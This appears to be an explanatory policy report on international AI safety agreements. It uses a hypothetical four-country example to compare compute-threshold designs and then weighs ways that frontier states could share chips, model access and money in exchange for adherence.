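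Dovia is rich and leads in AI, and its companies can manage a training run of 300 units. Estrel is also rich and can manage 100 units. Fenna is a middle-income country and can manage 10, while Garra is poor and can manage 1. To keep the example simple, nobody buys more chips.

The rules work as follows:

- The fixed list names only Dovia.
- The fixed threshold covers any run above 100 units, which is California's line of 10^26.
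- The falling threshold also starts at 100 units but drops to a third of its level each year.
- Under self-declaration, only Dovia declares itself a frontier state.
- Under staggered deadlines, Dovia and Estrel must comply at once, and Fenna and Garra from year 4.

The table covers the states that could train the dangerous model and shows which of them would need approval to train it with the least compute possible. The results are the same in years 1 and 2.

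| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed (units) | 243 | 81 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| **States able to train the model** | Dovia | Dovia, Estrel | Dovia, Estrel, Fenna | Dovia, Estrel, Fenna | All four |
| **States that need approval** | | | | | |
| Fixed list | Dovia | Dovia | Dovia | Dovia | Dovia |
| Fixed threshold | Dovia | None | None | None | None |
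| Falling threshold | Dovia | Dovia, Estrel | Dovia, Estrel, Fenna | Dovia, Estrel, Fenna | All four |
| Self-declaration | Dovia | Dovia | Dovia | Dovia | Dovia |
| Staggered deadlines | Dovia | Dovia, Estrel | Dovia, Estrel | Dovia, Estrel, Fenna | All four |

The fixed list has a gap after one year, when Estrel can train the model without approval. A Dovian company that disliked the rules could open a subsidiary there. Estrel would then have an industry to protect as well as an exemption, and the climate list suggests that other exempt states would help defend the exemption. By year 5, three of the four states could train the model without approval.

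The fixed threshold does even worse, because from year 1 it no longer covers this model in Dovia either. It would still cover larger runs, which produce more capable models, but models that pose the original danger would spread below it.

A much lower limit solves this problem. MIRI's ceiling of one unit would cover the dangerous model until about year 5 without revision, but it would also stop Fenna from using 10 units in year 0, three years before a run of that size could produce anything dangerous. Dovia would lose less, because it could keep using the large models it already had. Fenna could download the ones whose weights Dovian companies had published, but would have to rent access to the others.

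The falling threshold works perfectly in the table only because it falls at exactly the same rate as the compute needed for training. Real progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A similar advance in year 0 would cut the compute needed for the dangerous model from 243 units to about 34. The model would then be far below the threshold of 100, and would stay below it until someone lowered the threshold.

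Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to revise thresholds every year or even every couple of months. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change them immediately, subject to the council's approval after thirty days. Fast revision closes gaps but makes planning hard. A company in Fenna could spend a year preparing a training run that became illegal a week before it started.

Inspectors would also have to monitor more places each year. By year 5 the falling threshold would be about 4 × 10^23 operations, which the sixteen chips in MIRI's example could reach in ten months, so inspectors would have to watch university laboratories and small companies in all four states. A developer might also divide a training run among several small groups of chips, each below the size that triggers monitoring. To prevent this, the MIRI draft treats chips that work on the same task as one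 group wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to find them.

Self-declaration fails here for the same reason as the fixed list, although it lets Estrel declare itself without an amendment. Estrel would have a reason to do so only if it gained something, such as easier access to chips.

Staggered deadlines leave one gap, in year 3, when Fenna can train the model but does not yet have to comply. The ozone treaty's ten-year delay would have left Fenna exempt for seven years and Garra for five. During that delay, developing countries added somewhat more of a harmful chemical each year. Even a one-year gap might be too long if one bad model could cause a catastrophe, but a short gap is easier to accept if the main danger is a gradual rise in cyberattacks and fraud.

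Governments could close the gap by setting each state's deadline before the state is able to train the model. But the delay would then be worth very little, because the state could not train the model during that time anyway.

### Which duties can wait

A delay is more useful for duties that take staff and money. Garra's government might have nobody who can inspect a data centre, and the country has so few chips that giving it three years to register them would carry little risk. The MIRI draft gives every party the same 120 days, but Scher and colleagues consider starting with the largest sites. Data centres with more than 100,000 chips would register within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty. Poor states would then get extra time without anyone classifying them as poor, since few of them have data centres of that size. But owners of smaller sites would have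 longer to hide their chips.

Dues could follow the UN scale of assessments, as in the second MIRI draft. Governments recalculate that scale every three years, mainly from national income, so a country that grows richer pays more without having to accept a new classification. Using it in an AI agreement would avoid repeating the dispute over Annex II.

States without frontier AI might gain most from a limit on how long the ban lasts. MIRI's proposed halt could continue for decades, so some governments might never regain the option they gave up. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could also leave after an extraordinary event with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier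 data centre took to build.

Finke assumes that NATO members and China sign first and then press others to join, so most developing countries would not help set the term. They would at least get another chance to bargain when the term ended, unlike non-nuclear states since the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent.

Finke acknowledges that an end date also gives developers a reason to prepare for it. They could improve their methods during the five years and start large training runs the day the limit lapsed. In the example, even Garra could by then train the model that only Dovia could build when the agreement began.

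## What could frontier states share, and at what risk?

A state that promises not to train frontier models may reasonably want something in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things frontier states could offer: the means to build AI, access to finished models, and money. Chips are useful to a poor country but could also be used to train a dangerous model. Access to a finished model is safer, but the supplier can cut it off. Money carries neither risk, but donors may not pay it.

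### Motives for sharing

Some supporters of benefit-sharing want to help poor countries develop, or to protect them from losing industries that depend on cheap labour. Others want countries to have their own AI, so that foreign companies do not control the systems behind their public services. Sharing can also serve frontier states by winning customers for their companies, gaining support for the rules they favour and persuading other states to join a safety agreement.

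These motives can conflict. If the United States paid for a Kenyan ministry to use an American model, services might improve and an American company would gain a customer, but the ministry would depend more on a foreign supplier. Dennis and colleagues point out that such influence is a danger to people who value self-determination and an advantage to a strategist in the supplying state.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) offer a moral reason instead in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because nobody chooses where to be born and inventors build on knowledge from all over the world. One of their examples is the obstetric forceps, which a London family kept secret for more than a century while women died in childbirth. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for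 free.

If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right, a country is owed some benefits whether or not it signs a safety agreement, so frontier states could not fairly make every benefit conditional on signing. But they accept that the argument from human rights weakens once people's basic needs are met. A government could therefore supply medical AI to everyone and still bargain over other benefits.

### The means to build AI

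Governments could pool chips for other countries to use, on the model of CERN, or subsidize chip rental for developers in poor countries. They could also share data, training methods and technical education. Each of these is of little use without the others. Chips need electricity and engineers, and engineers often move abroad. In 2022, only about one in five AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

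If donors spent $3 billion on Nvidia's H100 chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, they could buy roughly 96,000, or 2,400 for each of 40 poor countries. That would transform research in most of those countries. But 2,400 chips could perform 10^24 operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, in about five days. Under an agreement as strict as MIRI's, donors could hardly hand out chips on this scale without inspections at every site.

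Renting out chips in a supplier's data centre is safer than letting other countries own them. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' work and check that nobody is training a high-risk model. The supplier could also stop the work, which protects against misuse but would leave a university in Nairobi, for example, dependent on a US company. Controls built into the chips might let countries own the chips while accepting limits on how they use them, but this would need much more research.

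### Export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The US government needs help from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, because a few companies control essential steps in making chips. These controls are meant to keep the ability to build AI from spreading, which conflicts with the purpose of technology transfer.

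The conflict extends beyond China, because a buyer elsewhere could resell the chips or rent them to a Chinese company. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, with exceptions for 18 close partners. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A government planning a data centre over several years cannot rely on rules that change this quickly.

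Some controls would probably remain even if the rivalry with China ended, because an agreement that limits training has to track chips. But a treaty could guarantee chips to any member that registers them and admits inspectors, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises nuclear equipment. The American government now decides each case itself. In November 2025 it allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Few poor countries could afford such a purchase even if the rules allowed it.

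Dennis and colleagues also warn that frontier states could use export controls to coerce other countries. A frontier state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction as a "benefit" in return for concessions.

### Access to finished models

Most people can benefit from a model without building one. A company can offer access through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model running on the company's computers. The company keeps the model's weights, so it can refuse dangerous requests and limit how customers modify the model.

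Price is still an obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does, though customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the discount. OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India later in 2025. Governments could also pay part of the price, as donors do for vaccines.

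A company can easily withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers. In early 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and several other countries. A government that ran its hospitals or tax office on a foreign model would be vulnerable to threats to cut off access, even if the supplier never carried them out.

Small states also worry that they could not turn a model off. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" for emergencies, and she said that it should be a condition of sale (allAfrica, 2026). She also agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. An agreement could give buyers both protections at little cost to poor countries, though companies would resist the liability.

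A country keeps any open-weight model it has downloaded, so it does not risk losing access later. But the developer cannot recall the model if someone finds a way to make weapons with it. Dennis and colleagues note that such harm could fall hardest on poor countries, which have less money to respond to an epidemic or a cyberattack.

Free weights do not guarantee useful access either. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University writes that a model with an open licence can still be out of reach because the data, computers and expertise needed to run it are elsewhere. He adds that no AI system has yet been certified as a digital public good, a label for open technology that serves development and meets safeguards. Models also perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and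 Caribbean creoles.

The least risky offer is internet connections and applications for particular tasks in health, farming and public services, which is where Dennis and colleagues recommend starting. A program that identifies crop disease is of little use to someone planning a cyberattack, but it is also unlikely to persuade a country such as India to give up training frontier models.

### Building a model together

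Governments could avoid depending on one supplier by owning a model jointly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would pool members' money, acquire or develop advanced models, and distribute them to people the market serves poorly. The Collaborative would work with leading companies and local organisations, but no government has yet created it.

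Acquiring models would be much cheaper than developing them. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI used $78 million of compute to train GPT-4 and that a single training run could cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. At that price, $3 billion would pay for the compute in three training runs, with nothing left for staff or running the models. The members would have to pay again to keep up.

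A successful joint developer would also add a competitor at the frontier, which could push the others to skimp on safety. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) deals with this by proposing a single international laboratory and a ban on advanced development everywhere else. All members would share the benefits, though the laboratory might have to limit who could work there for security reasons. The plan would give weaker states a stake in the only frontier developer, but the United States and China would first have to stop their own companies' frontier work.

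French President Emmanuel Macron said at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). This would reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies, but inspectors under an AI agreement would have more developers to check.

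### Money and the proposed UN fund

Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI, and money doesn't directly give them any dangerous capability. The largest UN proposal, however, would fund only AI capacity.

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would help the least prepared countries get basic computing, data and skills, adapt existing models, and write a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

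The proposal sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Grants would go mainly to the lowest tier, and countries that moved up would rely more on development loans and then on private investors. This is a form of graduation that applies only to support. A country's tier would not determine its safety duties, and a country would not have to join a safety agreement to receive a grant.

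Guterres suggested several ways to raise money:

- Technology companies could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would take $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher one. The model is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments such as France made that charge compulsory, while technology companies could decline to take part.
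- Donors could make legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and a public body could sell bonds backed by them. Similar bonds nearly doubled the budget of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in its first five years of using them. The bonds make money available sooner, but donors still have to provide it.
- Creditors could cancel debts if the debtor spent an equivalent sum on AI. A poor country might have more urgent uses for the money.
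- Companies could supply computing credits or training in return for access to new markets, which might tie recipients to those companies' products.

In February 2026 Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). Global Issues reported that in July he promised to present recommendations soon. The fund was still a proposal in late November.

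Some researchers have suggested taking a share of AI companies' profits instead. Under the 2019 Windfall Clause proposal, companies would commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world economy. Companies can make this commitment more easily before the profits exist, but they may abandon it once the profits appear. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

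A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund's value would tend to rise when AI companies did well, which might be when workers elsewhere lost their jobs. The dividends would give poor countries a kind of insurance, but someone would have to pay for the shares first.

### What governments and companies supply now

Existing programmes are much smaller than these proposals, or have uncertain funding:

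| Programme | Supplier | Size | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees to buy American AI | US Export-Import Bank | Nearly $8 million | Approved 2020–2023 |
| AI for development in Africa | Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners | £80 million | Announced 2023 |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | United States | $100 million | Announced 2024 |
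| Digital programme in Kenya | Microsoft and G42 | $1 billion | Announced 2024 |
| African AI fund | Not settled | $60 billion | Announced 2025 |
| AI training for developing countries | China | 5,000 places over five years | Pledged 2026 |

The $60 billion figure deserves little weight because, according to Guterres's report, several recent announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. The report also found that the new funds might not reach 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa.

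American policy has since moved from aid towards exports. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote complete packages of American AI abroad, including chips, data centres, models and applications. A buyer may get better technology this way than from a small grant, but it has to pay, and replacing one part later could be expensive.

President Xi Jinping announced China's training places in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). They average 1,000 a year, or about eight per country if divided evenly among some 130 developing countries. Eight places could help a ministry, but they are very few for a country the size of India. China probably provides more through the open-weight models its companies release, which foreign developers can use without joining a Chinese programme.

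China also has the new World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the organization's agreement promises "joint contribution for shared benefit", but that phrase does not commit China to supply any particular amount of compute.

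*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences where the benefits of AI go. A country can gain from this rivalry if both powers want its support, but one that neither needs may get very little, which is a reason to prefer a common fund.

### Would sharing buy adherence?

Every state gains if others prevent dangerous AI development, but each may gain more by staying outside an agreement and attracting developers who dislike the rules. Reserving some benefits for members would make staying outside less attractive. Dennis and colleagues compare the idea to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered help with civilian nuclear power. Scholefield and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which states that met the safety rules would also have to restrict trade in AI products with states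 that did not.

Suppose full access to frontier models is worth $100 million a year to a country, and free open-weight models already give it $40 million of that. Full access would add $60 million a year, but the country thinks there is a 60% chance that the frontier states will keep their promise to provide it, so the expected benefit is $36 million. The country joins the agreement because that is more than the $30 million a year that joining would cost it in inspections and lost business.

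If its trust falls to 40%, it stays out because the expected gain is only $24 million. It also stays out if its trust remains at 60% but free models improve enough to provide $60 million of the value, because the expected gain is again $24 million.

Low trust is a realistic assumption. Rich countries reached their $100 billion climate finance goal two years late, and in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Binding pledges and payment in advance would help. An agreement could also let members suspend some duties if the promised support stopped. But a state that had spent five years without training large models could not quickly make up the lost time, and letting it resume dangerous training would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

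The availability of free models may be a harder problem to solve. People in most countries can already use leading chatbots, and developers have downloaded open-weight models hundreds of millions of times. Frontier states could offer something better, such as early access to their best models, but they will be most reluctant to share those because of their military and commercial value.

Members could instead stop supplying any AI to states that stay out. In the example, the country would then lose the $40 million it now gets without joining. It would join even if it did not trust the promise, but it would be doing so to avoid a punishment. The ozone treaty paired its trade limits with an exemption for non-members that complied with its rules and, later, with funding. Restrictions on AI without similar terms would give developing countries good grounds to call the agreement coercive.

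Sharing could also speed up a race between states. A state three years behind may see no point in competing, but one that receives chips and training methods and is then only six months behind might try to win. Dennis and colleagues report that some economic models of AI competition predict this effect. They also describe the opposite possibility, that a state sure of sharing in the gains would have less reason to race because losing would harm it less.

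Which effect is stronger probably depends on what frontier states share. Money and monitored access make losing less harmful to a state but do little to help it build a rival model. Chips and training methods help a state catch up, so they are safe to offer only if inspectors can see how the state uses them. But the countries most able to disrupt an agreement are likely to want the chips.

The clearest evidence that access can change behaviour comes from one of those countries. In 2023 and 2024 G42, which wanted American chips and partners, said it would remove Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it under an agreement backed by both governments. A rich buyer can thus be persuaded to make costly concessions for frontier technology. But G42 accepted one supplier's terms, which are easier to enforce than a treaty, and its concessions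 served American interests at least as much as safety.

A few million dollars' worth of training and computing might be enough to persuade poor countries to join, because most have no frontier developers to restrain. Their adherence would still be useful, since they could refuse to host developers trying to avoid the rules and help trace smuggled chips. India would be much harder to persuade, because it would be giving up the chance of a major industry. Such benefits would not persuade the United States and China, which would be supplying most of them.

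White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said at the UN in September 2026 that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). As long as the United States holds that position, it may offer other countries access in return for loyalty, but it is unlikely to do so in return for their joining a global safety agreement.

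Other states have something to trade too, because AI companies want to sell to their people. Macron told the summit in Barbados that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market. By then, 18 heads of state and government had signed the Call. Barbados could not change an American company's behaviour by closing its own market, but the European Union, India and Brazil might if they acted together.
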